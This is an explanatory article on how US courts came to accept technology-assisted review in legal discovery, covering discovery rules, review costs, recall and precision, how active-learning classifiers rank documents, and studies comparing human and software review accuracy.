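# How courts came to accept machine reading of documents in legal discovery

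## Discovery and the volume of documents lawyers must search

Discovery is the stage before trial in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant documents on request. English lawyers call it disclosure. It depends on an unusual degree of trust, because the side that holds the documents searches its own files and decides what to hand over. For most of the twentieth century, people made that decision by reading the documents. Then companies began to keep millions of emails, and reading them all became unaffordable. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, Andrew Peck (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote what appears to be the first judicial opinion approving software that predicts which documents matter, so that people need to look at only some of them. Lawyers now mostly call this technology-assisted review, or TAR.

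Broad discovery dates only from September 1938, when the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the rulebook for civil cases in the US federal courts, took effect, according to *Mandating Reasonableness in a Reasonable Inquiry* (Oot, Kershaw and Roitblat, 2010). Before that, English and American courts allowed little discovery. Edson Sunderland, the scholar who drafted the discovery provisions, included every type of discovery then known in the United States, and the drafting committee kept nearly all of them while dropping several of the constraints. A litigant may send the other side written questions, question its witnesses under oath before trial, and request its documents, and it is the document requests that create the problem of volume.

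### Who asks and who searches

The requesting party sends a list of what it wants. In an employment case, one item might be every email about promotions in a certain office over three years. The producing party works out where such material could be, collects it, reviews it, and hands over ("produces") what the requests cover. A document the requests cover is called "responsive," even if it hurts the producing party's case or could never be shown to a jury.

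Some responsive documents stay back all the same. A privileged document is one that the law shields from the opponent, typically a confidential exchange between a client and its lawyer, or a lawyer's notes in preparation for trial. A reviewer therefore has two decisions to make about each document, and the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. If the reviewer misses a responsive email, the requesting party loses evidence it had a right to and will probably never learn of the loss. If a privileged email slips through, the opponent gets to read the producing party's legal advice. (The parties can agree beforehand what follows from a slip of that sort, and a judge can write the agreement into an order.)

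A company accused of discrimination searches its own emails for evidence of it, partly for practical reasons. The company has the files, its staff know the abbreviations and project names in them, and an opponent searching the archive would see privileged and private material. The other reason is professional duty. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ethics and E-Discovery* describes lawyers' obligations to inquire reasonably, to make a diligent effort to respond and not to conceal relevant material, and says these obligations apply to email just as they did to paper files.

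Nobody outside the producing party is well placed to check what it has left out. Oot and colleagues quote a remark by the judge Frank Easterbrook that the Supreme Court repeated in 2007: "The judicial officer always knows less than the parties." The requesting party sees only the documents it receives and has to guess at the rest. Peck observed that even the producing party's own lawyers often do not know what is in their client's files.

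### The signature and the limit

Two provisions of Rule 26 of the Federal Rules limit how parties can use this system. Rule 26(g), adopted in 1983, requires at least one lawyer to sign every discovery request, response and objection. By signing a response, the lawyer certifies, on the basis of a "reasonable inquiry", that it is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome for a case of that kind. A lawyer who signs without making the inquiry risks sanctions.

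The standard is objective, so good intentions do not satisfy it. Oot and colleagues trace the idea of reasonableness to an English case of 1837 about a Mr Menlove, who stacked his hay so badly that it caught fire by itself and burned down his neighbour's buildings. He argued, in effect, that he had used his best judgment, but the court held him to the care of a prudent person. A modern equivalent is *Venator v. Interstate Res., Inc* (2016), from a federal court in Georgia. The defence lawyers passed the discovery requests to the client's human-resources manager, who searched alone and inadequately. The lawyers did not supervise the manager, involve the IT department or follow up, and the court found two violations of Rule 26(g).

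Lawyers have disagreed about whether the signature also promises that the search found everything. The rule contains the words "complete and correct", and Oot and colleagues quoted them as the standard for discovery responses. The plaintiffs before Peck made the same argument against predictive software. He answered that those words apply only to initial disclosures, the information each side must volunteer about witnesses and exhibits it may use itself. The text of the rule supports his reading. He added that with over three million emails no lawyer could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method. Every practical way of searching a large archive involves knowingly leaving some responsive documents unfound, which a rule requiring completeness would forbid. Under a duty of reasonable inquiry, lawyers can argue about how good a search has to be and try to settle the question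 with numbers.

The other provision is proportionality, the rule that the burden of discovery must fit the needs and value of the case. It too entered the rules in 1983, and judges were slow to use it. The rulemakers strengthened it in 1993, added a reminder in 2000 after hearing repeatedly that courts were not applying it as intended, and in 2015 moved it into Rule 26(b)(1), the sentence that defines what a party may ask for at all. Since then a party may obtain material that is relevant, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. The rule lists what to weigh:

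- the importance of the issues at stake
- the amount in controversy
- each side's access to the relevant information
- the parties' resources
- the importance of the discovery in resolving the issues
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit

In its note, printed in the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the drafting committee clarifies that a producing party may not refuse a request with a boilerplate complaint that it is disproportionate. Money is only one factor, since employment and free-speech cases can matter far beyond the sum in dispute. When an individual sues a large organisation, the burden will fall more heavily on the side with more information, "and properly so". The committee also encourages courts and parties to consider cheaper computer-based search as reliable methods become available. Peck's opinion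 was three years old by the time of the amendment, so the committee was endorsing a development already under way.

### What it costs to read everything

The case before Peck shows why the pressure grew. Five women accused an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of discrimination, and the case involved over three million emails. If a reviewer gets through 50 an hour, reading them all would take 60,000 hours, or thirty people working full time for a year (at 2,000 hours each). MSL estimated that reviewing and producing 40,000 documents would cost $200,000, or $5 each. At that rate, three million would cost $15 million. Nobody spent that sum, and MSL had no reason to estimate low, since it was arguing for a small review. But even a fifth of that amount would be a heavy expense.

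The best-known evidence on actual spending comes from *Where the Money Goes*, published the same year (2012) by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of RAND, a nonprofit policy institute. Eight very large companies, three of them in pharmaceuticals, biotechnology or medical devices, agreed to share their spending records in confidence. Each company chose at least five cases, and the study had usable cost data for 57, including some regulatory investigations. RAND divided the cost into collection (finding and gathering the files), processing (removing duplicates and converting the rest into usable form) and review. In the typical case, review accounted for about 73 percent of the cost, processing 19 percent and collection 8 percent. These are medians, adjusted to add up to 100. Outside law firms received about 70 percent of total spending.

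The companies chose their own cases, and eight very large companies do not represent American litigants as a whole, as RAND warned. The figures are good enough to support the narrower claim that in large productions at large companies, most of the money went to reading documents.

The companies had already tried to make review cheaper. They replaced junior associates at law firms with temporary contract lawyers hired by the project, and some sent documents to English-speaking lawyers in India and the Philippines. RAND thought American contract rates had probably hit bottom, and that worries about security, supervision and privilege would limit the offshore work. Faster reading could save little more. The highest claimed rate for a motivated reviewer was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader skims about 1,000 words a minute and takes in half of them, so 36 seconds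 is enough for 600 words, or a page and a half, with no time left to think or click a button. Software that grouped near-identical documents or gathered emails into conversations helped reviewers work in a sensible order, but somebody still had to read most of the documents. RAND estimated that review costs would have to fall by about three-quarters to match processing costs, and saw no way to achieve this by changing whom companies hired or making reviewers work faster. It thought predictive software might do it, though none of the eight companies was using it for review.

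Newer cost figures are weaker. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery's *Market Intelligence* puts review at 62 percent of spending on the three tasks in 2025 and projects 52 percent for 2030. A companion article puts 2025 review spending at roughly $12.16 billion of a worldwide total of $19.61 billion. ComplexDiscovery presents the drop from 73 to 62 percent as a trend and attributes much of it to software. That may be right, but the 73 percent is a median of 57 cases and the 62 percent comes from a model of the worldwide market, so the difference is weak evidence of a trend.

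ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) reports a survey of 53 people in the business, taken between December 2025 and February 2026. About 77 percent put attorney review at $25 an hour or more, and about 53 percent put on-site review at 50 cents a document or more, while a third did not know the price per document. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (2026) notes that these answers are perceptions rather than invoiced prices. The hourly and per-document figures are consistent, since $25 an hour at 50 documents an hour is 50 cents a document. At that price, reviewing the three million emails would cost $1.5 million, a tenth of the earlier figure, but would still take 60,000 hours.

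### Keyword search

Well before predictive software, lawyers avoided reading every document by searching for keywords. The two sides, or sometimes the producing party alone, drew up a list of terms, often joined by connectors, as in "promotion AND Da Silva Moore". A computer retrieved the documents that matched, and reviewers read only those.

Peck, borrowing a comparison from the lawyer Ralph Losey, likened the usual way of choosing search terms to the children's card game Go Fish. The requesting party guesses at words without knowing how the other side's employees talk. If they called a demotion a "realignment", a search for "demotion" misses it. Common words also bring in many irrelevant documents. In Peck's case, "training" produced 165,208 hits, "compensation" 55,602, "bonus" 40,756, "diversity" 38,315 and the lead plaintiff's name 201,179. Reading all 501,060 hits at $5 each would have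 cost about $2.5 million. They would cover at most about a sixth of the three million emails, since one email could contain several of the terms.

Judges had begun to lose patience with untested keyword searches before 2012. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe* (2008), which Oot and colleagues quote at length, the court wanted the party that chose a search method to test it, explain the choice and show that it had carried out the search properly. Researchers who measured keyword searches found that they could miss far more than the searchers believed. Before TAR, lawyers in many large cases were often already using a crude mechanical rule, the presence or absence of a word, instead of carefully reading every page. That rule decided which documents no person would ever see, and lawyers signed for the results under Rule 26(g).

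### Recall, precision and prevalence

To say that one search is better than another, one needs to separate two ways in which a search can be bad. It can miss responsive documents, and it can bring in documents that are not responsive. Information scientists have a measure for each, and lawyers took them over with some difficulty. Grossman and Cormack (2013), in *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review*, complained of widespread misunderstanding of the statistical terms. (Maura Grossman was then a litigation lawyer in New York, Gordon Cormack a professor at the University of Waterloo, and their research on TAR had already influenced Peck.)

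In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, 50 are responsive. A review marks 80 as responsive, and 40 of those actually are.

| | Really responsive | Really not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Marked not responsive | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. If it found 40 out of 50, recall is 80 percent. Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are. If the review marked 80 documents and 40 were responsive, precision is 50 percent. Prevalence is the share of the whole collection that is responsive, regardless of what the review finds. If 50 out of 1,000 documents are responsive, prevalence is 5 percent.

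A party can easily raise either measure at the expense of the other. Handing over all 1,000 documents would give perfect recall but only 5 percent precision, and the opponent would have to sort through 950 nonresponsive documents. Handing over a single responsive email would give perfect precision but only 2 percent recall. Plain accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is misleading when prevalence is low. A reviewer who marked every document "not responsive" without opening any would be right 950 times out of 1,000 but would miss every responsive document.

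Precision is also easier to check than recall. To measure precision, someone reads the 80 documents that the review marked responsive and counts how many actually are. Recall depends on the 10 responsive documents that the review missed. These are among the other 920, which nobody has read if the review was a keyword search.

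## How the software learns to rank documents

A keyword search yields only hits and misses, whereas TAR software gives each document a score. Reviewers first mark some documents in the collection as responsive or not. The software finds which words tend to go with each label, uses them to score the remaining documents, and sorts those documents from most to least likely to be responsive. The lawyers still have to decide how far down the list reviewers will read.

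### From words to a score

The software starts by extracting the text of every document and turning it into a list of features, usually words, without keeping their order. In the simplest scheme, a word counts as 1 if the document contains it and 0 if it does not. Many systems also count repetitions but give each additional one less weight, so an email that mentions a bonus ten times does not score ten times as high as one that mentions it once.

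Features need not be whole words. In their 2014 study, *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman used overlapping strings of four characters from the first 30,000 bytes of each document, including the sender, recipients, subject line and date. "Promotion" and "promotions" share six such strings, so the software can detect the resemblance without a dictionary.

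Next come the labels. A reviewer reads a document and marks it responsive or not, and the software fits a model to these decisions. A common choice is logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each word a weight. Roughly speaking, the weight is positive if the word points towards responsive documents and negative if it points away from them. To score a document, the software adds the weights of the words in it to a fixed starting value. It then converts the total, s, into a probability:

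p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A total of zero gives 50 percent, and higher totals give higher probabilities.

Suppose the requesting party in a case like *Da Silva Moore* wants every email about the promotion of women at an advertising firm. The word "promotion" is a poor guide there, because people in advertising also use it for coupons and discounts. Email A reads "Let's hold her promotion to director until she is back from maternity leave." Email B reads "The client wants the coupon promotion live by Friday." A model with only five words might score them like this (the weights are invented):

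| | Weight | Email A | Email B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| promotion | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| maternity | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
| director | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| client | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| coupon | −2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | | +1.5 | −4.0 |
| Probability | | 82% | 1.8% |

A keyword search for "promotion" would have returned both emails. The model puts A far above B because of the other words in them.

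The software learns the weights by repeatedly correcting its errors. Suppose a reviewer opens Email B and marks it responsive, because the coupon campaign was the project that cost the plaintiff her promotion. The model had predicted 0.018 and the right answer was 1, an error of about 0.98. The software adds some fraction of that error, say half, to the starting value and to the weight of each word in the email. Each goes up by 0.49, and the email's probability rises from 1.8 percent to about 12 percent. The probability of every other email that mentions coupons rises too. If other emails about coupons were marked not responsive, they would lower the weight of "coupon" again. The software goes through all the labelled documents repeatedly until the weights stop changing much. Programs commonly also penalise large weights, so that a word from one or two documents cannot dominate.

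For their main experiments, Cormack and Grossman used a support vector machine, which fits the weights by a different rule but still scores a document by adding them up. They repeated most of the work with logistic regression and got similar results.

Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021) explain in *Goldilocks* that users typically discard the model after a case because the next lawsuit will involve a different search and because the model might leak confidential information. The model only has to sort the collection it learned from.

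### Training first or training throughout

In the workflow that vendors call TAR 1.0, people finish training the model before they use it. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), the work of more than 50 practitioners, describe the usual process. (EDRM publishes guidance on electronic discovery.) Lawyers label a random sample of the collection, called the control set, and set it aside for testing. They then label training documents in rounds, comparing the model's decisions on the control set with their own after each round. When another round no longer brings much improvement, they stop training. The model then scores the whole collection, and the lawyers choose a cutoff score. A cutoff of 50 percent would include Email A but exclude Email B.

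A badly trained model can still reach high recall if the lawyers set a lower cutoff, but reviewers then have to read many more nonresponsive documents.

There are two main ways to choose the training documents. In simple passive learning, people pick the documents at random or find them by searching. In simple active learning, the software picks the ones it is least certain about, those with a probability near 50 percent. Labeling an email at 48 percent would usually change the model more than labeling Email B. The training rounds that Peck approved in 2012 belonged to the TAR 1.0 family.

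Continuous active learning, sold as TAR 2.0, trains the software throughout the review rather than in a separate stage. Reviewers label a first batch of documents, typically from a keyword search, and the software fits a model and ranks everything else. The reviewers read the top-ranked documents, the software fits a new model to all the labels so far, and the cycle repeats. Reviewers therefore read likely responsive documents from early on. They stop when new batches contain few responsive documents, and researchers have proposed statistical rules for when to stop. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) tested a later version of the method that needs only a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document to start.

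The EDRM/Duke guidelines warn that "TAR 1.0" and "TAR 2.0" can be marketing terms with various meanings. It is more useful to ask a vendor how the software selects training documents and how the team decides that training is complete.

### The 2014 experiment

In a paper presented at SIGIR, the main academic conference on information retrieval, Cormack and Grossman compared the three workflows on eight review tasks. Four tasks came from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. These involved requests for one company's documents on subjects ranging from prepaid commodity trades to fantasy football. The other four came from real legal matters. Cormack and Grossman simulated the human reviewer. Whenever a workflow needed a label for a document, their program used the one a person had given it in an earlier review, even if that label was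 wrong.

The table shows how many thousands of documents a reviewer had to read, including those used for training, to reach 75 percent recall. For the two TAR 1.0 workflows, it shows the best result across all training set sizes, though a real team could pick the best size only in hindsight.

| Task | Collection | Prevalence | Continuous active learning | Simple active learning | Simple passive learning |
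|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 723,537 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 723,537 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 723,537 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 723,537 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 1,118,116 | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 409,277 | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 293,549 | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 405,796 | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Random training did worst on every task, and on task 203 it required more than sixteen times as much reading as continuous active learning. This makes sense because, at a prevalence of 0.25 percent, a thousand random documents contain only two or three responsive ones, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from. The gap was smaller on task D, partly because no method could have required reading far fewer than 18,000 documents. The collection held 15,926 responsive documents, and even a perfect search would have had to show the reviewer about 11,900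 of them.

Simple active learning looks almost as good as continuous active learning in the table, but that result depends on stopping the training at the right moment. On task 201, a team that stopped after 5,000 training documents would have read 7,000 documents in all, while a team that stopped after 2,000 would have read 237,000.

Cormack and Grossman also started continuous active learning from 1,000 random documents, and most tasks went about as well as when it started from keyword searches, or slightly worse. Lawyers disagreed about how to choose the first documents, and some held that they must be a random sample or they would bias the model. On task 203, the random sample contained only two responsive documents, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 documents, nearly the whole collection, to reach 75 percent recall. The keyword searches that worked better were crude. The search for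 task 201, "pre-pay" or "swap", found only 44 percent of the responsive documents, and fewer than 4 percent of its hits were responsive. It would be a bad way to choose which documents to produce, but it supplied enough examples to start the learning.

The study had limitations. The simulated reviewer always gave a document the same label, which real reviewers do not. Responsive documents made up no more than 4 percent of the collection in any task, and Cormack and Grossman expected the advantage over random training to shrink in collections with a higher share of them. For the four legal matters, the answer key consisted of the documents the party had produced in the original review, so a workflow was not penalized for missing a responsive document that the original review had also missed.

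Cormack and Grossman also had a stake in the result. They later registered "Continuous Active Learning" as a trademark, which they disclose in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020). They add that nobody had yet independently evaluated the commercial products that claimed to work similarly.

Other researchers have qualified the ranking of the workflows. *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) suggests that active learning may be better suited to starting the training than to running the whole review. Yang (2024), in *Contextualization with SPLADE for High Recall Retrieval*, reports that continuous review of the top-ranked documents is cheapest when every document costs the same to read. If senior lawyers label the training documents and cheaper reviewers read the rest, it can cost less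 to train on uncertain documents first and then stop training. The EDRM/Duke guidelines did not recommend one workflow over another. The case against purely random training when relevant documents are rare is much stronger than the case for any one kind of active learning.

### Neural language models

A model that adds up word weights treats "promotion" as the same word in both emails. Neural language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, represent each word based on the words around it, but they have brought only modest and uneven gains in TAR.

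Yang and colleagues (2021) tested BERT in simulated reviews of two collections, about 160,000 news stories and 137,000 emails to and from Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida. On the news stories, BERT cut the cost of review by 10 to 15 percent compared with logistic regression, provided that training labels were expensive and the researchers had first adapted BERT to the collection by the right amount. On the emails, even after the same adaptation, reviewers had to read on average around three times as many documents with BERT as with logistic regression, though results varied so much that many of the differences were not statistically significant. A BERT run took about 18 hours on graphics processors, while a logistic regression run took less than half a minute on an ordinary processor.

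The likely explanation is that BERT had learned from books and Wikipedia, which are more like news stories than like letters from constituents about Florida politics. Mao, Koopman and Zuccon repeated the work in *A Reproducibility Study of Goldilocks* (2024), and Yang reads their results as confirming this explanation. BERT's general knowledge of English also helps less in TAR than elsewhere, because the model has to sort only the collection it trains on and soon learns that collection's vocabulary from the reviewers' labels.

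Yang (2024) got better results by using a neural model only to describe the documents and leaving the ranking to logistic regression. The neural model, SPLADE, reads each document once, at the start, and lists words that fit its meaning, including some that do not appear in it. An email about having a baby might get "maternity". Logistic regression then learns from these lists in the usual way. Used alone, the lists saved about 5 percent of the reading on the Bush emails and nothing on the news. When Yang averaged the scores with those of a model trained on the original words, the savings rose to about 17 percent on the emails and 10 percent on the news. These simulations assumed correct labels and a review that stopped exactly at 80 percent recall, so a real review might save less.

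The older methods were still competitive in October 2026. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) trained a ten-year-old version of their method on 2,000 labelled documents from an archive of opioid litigation. They found it about as effective as a commercial tool that uses a language model with written instructions. Once the documents were in numerical form, training and scoring took eight seconds. The test covered only one legal matter, and Cormack and Grossman were again evaluating their own method.

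### What the score leaves out

The arithmetic behind a TAR score doesn't account for what a document argues. For example, the five-word model gives the same 82 percent as Email A to both "Hold her promotion to director because of the maternity leave" and "We can't hold her promotion to director because of maternity leave, it's illegal". Both emails are responsive, so the model works as intended. Responsiveness depends largely on a document's subject, and words are a good guide to that. But a lawyer would see that the first email could win the case for the plaintiff and the second could help the firm.

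The score measures how closely a document resembles the ones that reviewers marked responsive, not how important it is. A routine personnel form with the right three words would also get 82 percent, so someone has to read the documents to find the few that matter. Continuous active learning helps because reviewers see strong candidates early, whereas training on uncertain documents fills their first days with borderline ones.

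Some documents contain little or no text for the software to analyze. A photograph or an audio recording has none, and a scanned letter has none until character-recognition software extracts it, perhaps with errors. A spreadsheet may be mostly numbers. A National Law Review article on culling documents advises lawyers to handle some non-text files separately and to examine certain kinds of image carefully. Very long documents can also cause problems. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 software ignored everything after the first 30,000 bytes, and Yang and colleagues cut each document to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) for BERT.

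Short messages have the same problem. "OK, go ahead" may be the approval that decides the case, but none of its words distinguish it from thousands of other approvals. The five-word model would give it only the starting value, which works out to 12 percent. The message's meaning depends on the one before it, so grouping a conversation into one document can help.

A code word, such as "realignment" for a demotion, also starts with no weight and gains it only when a reviewer labels a document that contains it. TAR has an advantage over keyword search here because nobody has to guess the code word. A document that contains it may rank high for its other words, and once reviewers have marked a few such documents, the software gives the code word weight too. If the writers are careful enough to use only ordinary words, the software may never learn the code.

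A word-based model trained only on labeled English emails learns nothing about words in other languages, such as the German "Beförderung" (promotion). EDRM's *Guidelines for E-Discovery Processing* (2022) treats language detection as a separate step, and a ComplexDiscovery checklist drawn from the EDRM/Duke guidelines includes the question of how a team will handle foreign-language documents.

Rare issues are harder, because software that works well overall may still miss nearly all of one kind of responsive document. Cormack and Grossman (2014) imagined a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets in which 1 percent of each is responsive. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets. On average one of these would be responsive, but more than a third of such training sets would contain no responsive spreadsheets. The model could then learn that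 spreadsheets are never responsive and give low scores to all 1,000 responsive ones.

If the starting documents cover only one kind of relevant material, the software can miss the rest. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a neural classifier to find social media comments that attacked religious groups, which made up about 1.3 percent of the collection. All 50 hateful comments in the starting set were about Muslims. When the software chose further training documents whose classification was least certain, the finished classifier found only 2 percent of the attacks on other religions. When it chose the documents least like those already labelled, the classifier found 55 percent. The two classifiers scored almost the same on the usual overall measure of quality. On news articles, where the missing topic was easier to recognise, almost every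 strategy for choosing documents found it.

These were not legal documents, and Silcock and Löwe did not test continuous active learning, in which reviewers read the documents the software ranks highest. Cormack and Grossman had argued in 2014 that a blind spot could hardly last under this method, because reviewers run out of easy documents and the software has to move on to less obvious ones. That is plausible if the review goes on long enough. A team that stops when new batches contain few responsive documents might stop just before it reaches a different kind of responsive document.

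### Reading order and exclusion

How much these failures matter depends on how the lawyers use the ranking. If they use it only to set the reading order, they start with the most promising documents but eventually read everything, so they still find a responsive email with a score of 12 percent, only later. If they stop reading at a cutoff above 12 percent, nobody reads the email, and the requesting party never gets it.

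Continuous active learning also excludes documents, even though a person reads everything that goes to the other side. On task 201, the reviewer had found 75 percent of the responsive documents after reading about 6,000 documents. A team that stopped there would leave more than 99 percent of the collection unread, including about 600 responsive documents.

The lawyers also have to decide who makes the final call on the documents that the software ranks highest. Cormack and Grossman (2026) call a review "filtered" if people read the documents the software selects and can reject them, and "unfiltered" if every document it selects counts as responsive. In the opioid study, reviewers worked through about three-quarters of the collection in the order set by an active-learning tool. Judging by a random sample, that portion held 97 percent of the documents that a senior expert considered responsive,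 but the reviewers rejected so many of these that recall fell to 64 percent. The tool can therefore look effective or ineffective depending on which figure is quoted.

When a party excludes documents in several steps, the losses compound. Many lawyers still run a keyword search to shrink the collection before they load it into TAR software. Grossman and Cormack (2020) give the example of a keyword search, a TAR ranking and a team of reviewers that each keep 85 percent of the responsive documents that reach them. Together they keep 61 percent, compared with 72 percent without the keyword search. If each step keeps only 70 percent, about a third of the responsive documents remain after all three.

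## How accurate human review is, and how it compared with the software

Whether a recall of 60 or 75 percent is acceptable depends partly on what people achieve when they read every document. In 2007 the Sedona Conference, a legal research group whose guidance American judges often cite, called it a myth that careful reading finds nearly everything, a belief many lawyers held. Grossman and Cormack (2011) set out to refute that belief with numbers in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*. Judges cited the article, and Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* opens with Peck's opinion in *Da Silva Moore*. The article was the most direct evidence the courts had, because earlier researchers had mostly measured how well lawyers search or how often two readers agree, rather than how accurate manual review is.

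### A search that found one document in five

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested STAIRS, an IBM program that could find any word or combination of words in the full text of documents. The test used a real lawsuit, for which the defence had loaded just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into the program. According to *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010), the case concerned a San Francisco Bay Area train that had failed to stop at the end of the line.

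The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into search queries and sent the lawyer copies of the documents they found. The lawyer graded each one as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

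To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from the parts of the remaining collection where they expected to find more relevant documents. The lawyers graded these without knowing that they came from outside their own searches. Blair and Maron used 11 of the requests to check their methods and scored the other 40. On those 40, precision averaged 79 percent and recall averaged 20 percent, with recall ranging from less than 3 percent to 79 percent. The average recall was an upper estimate, because the samples came from only part of the collection, and relevant documents anywhere else would have lowered it.

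The searchers had failed to guess the words people used. They searched for "accident", but people who might have been to blame tended to write "unfortunate situation", and some letter writers referred only to "the subject of your last letter". One technical system appeared under five different names, and Blair and Maron spent more than forty hours tracing them before they ran out of time.

Narrowing a search made it miss more relevant documents. A single common word could bring back over 10,000 documents, so searchers required additional words. Such a search finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of each word and the document contains it. If each of those chances is 70 percent and they are independent, a search that requires five words depends on ten of them and finds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 percent, of the relevant documents.

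Blair and Maron's study did not test manual review, because nobody read the whole collection. The lawyers read only the documents that the queries retrieved. Their grades hardly changed when Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents several times without saying so. Blair and Maron favoured more human reading, with a person assigning index terms to each document. The computer scientist Gerard Salton blamed the searchers more than the system. Grossman and Cormack report that he argued broader queries would have found more, but with lower precision.

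The study is strong evidence against keyword search, which lawyers were already using, and against trusting searchers' own estimates of their success. The lawyers knew the case thoroughly and could revise their searches almost without limit, yet they overestimated their recall nearly fourfold. They could see that most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but they had no way to see the relevant ones they had missed.

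### How often two readers agree

Nobody has a list of right answers against which to measure a reviewer's accuracy, so researchers usually compare reviewers with each other.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, did so with material from TREC, the search evaluations that NIST runs. For 49 search topics, a primary assessor wrote the description of what counted as relevant, and a second and a third assessor judged the same documents independently. Each of the three sets contained 14,968 judgments. Voorhees measured their overlap:

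overlap = documents both assessors marked relevant ÷ documents at least one of them marked relevant

The overlap was 42, 43 and 49 percent for the three pairs of assessors, so each pair disagreed on slightly more than half of the documents that at least one of them judged relevant. If the primary assessor was always right, the second had a recall of 53 percent and the third 62 percent, both with a precision of a little over 80 percent. Voorhees concluded that a search system could not be expected to do much better than 65 percent recall at 65 percent precision, because people agreed with each other only to that extent.

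These assessors were professionals but not lawyers. TREC's Legal Track found little support for the belief, common among lawyers, that a discovery request defines its target more precisely than an ordinary search and that legal training makes people better judges of it. In 2006, as Roitblat and colleagues report, a second assessor agreed with the first on about 76 percent of a balanced sample. In 2008, new assessors confirmed only 58 percent of the documents that earlier ones had called relevant, and called 18 percent of the rejected ones relevant. Most of the 2008 assessors were law students, and the samples were small. Barnett and Godjevac (2011), consultants at the records company Iron Mountain, compared seven groups of reviewers. They too found low agreement, and no group did clearly better than the others.

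Voorhees was mainly interested in a more reassuring result, that the competing search systems stayed in nearly the same order when she replaced one assessor's judgments with another's. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes the same stability in several older studies. Labels that are too unreliable to measure how good a method is may therefore still show which of two methods is better, but only if their errors do not favour either method.

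### The Verizon merger review

Roitblat and colleagues, who also wrote *Mandating Reasonableness*, began with a review that Verizon had already paid for. Verizon was buying the telephone company MCI, and the Justice Department demanded documents to examine the deal for antitrust problems. The review involved 225 lawyers and ran sixteen hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. They went through 1.6 million items at a cost of $13.6 million, or about $8.50 each, and Verizon produced 176,440 of them.

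About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without seeing the original decisions. Two e-discovery companies also ran their software over the 1.8 million documents that were still usable. Roitblat and colleagues then compared the teams' and the software's decisions with the original ones. They reasoned that the law requires a reasonable search and that lawyers already accepted manual review as reasonable, so software should also count as reasonable if it matched the original decisions as well as a second group of people did.

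In the table, recall and precision treat the original review as correct. The kappa figures and the last row follow from the published counts.

| | Marked responsive | Agreement with original | Recall | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team A | 24.2% | 75.6% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 0.16 |
| Human team B | 28.8% | 72.0% | 53.9% | 18.3% | 0.15 |
| System C | 16.0% | 83.2% | 45.8% | 27.1% | 0.25 |
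| System D | 16.9% | 83.6% | 52.7% | 29.5% | 0.29 |
| Marking nothing responsive | 0% | 90% | 0% | – | 0 |

The software agreed with the original review more often than the two human teams did. The teams agreed with each other on only 70 percent of the documents.

But raw agreement is as misleading as plain accuracy when few documents are responsive, and a reviewer who rejected everything unread would have beaten all four. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

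kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If team A and the original lawyers had marked documents at random, each in their actual proportions, they would have agreed on 70.8 percent. They actually agreed on 75.6 percent, so kappa is 0.048 / 0.292, or 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The systems still score higher on this measure. Roitblat and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because software treats similar documents alike, while tired or distracted people add random variation.

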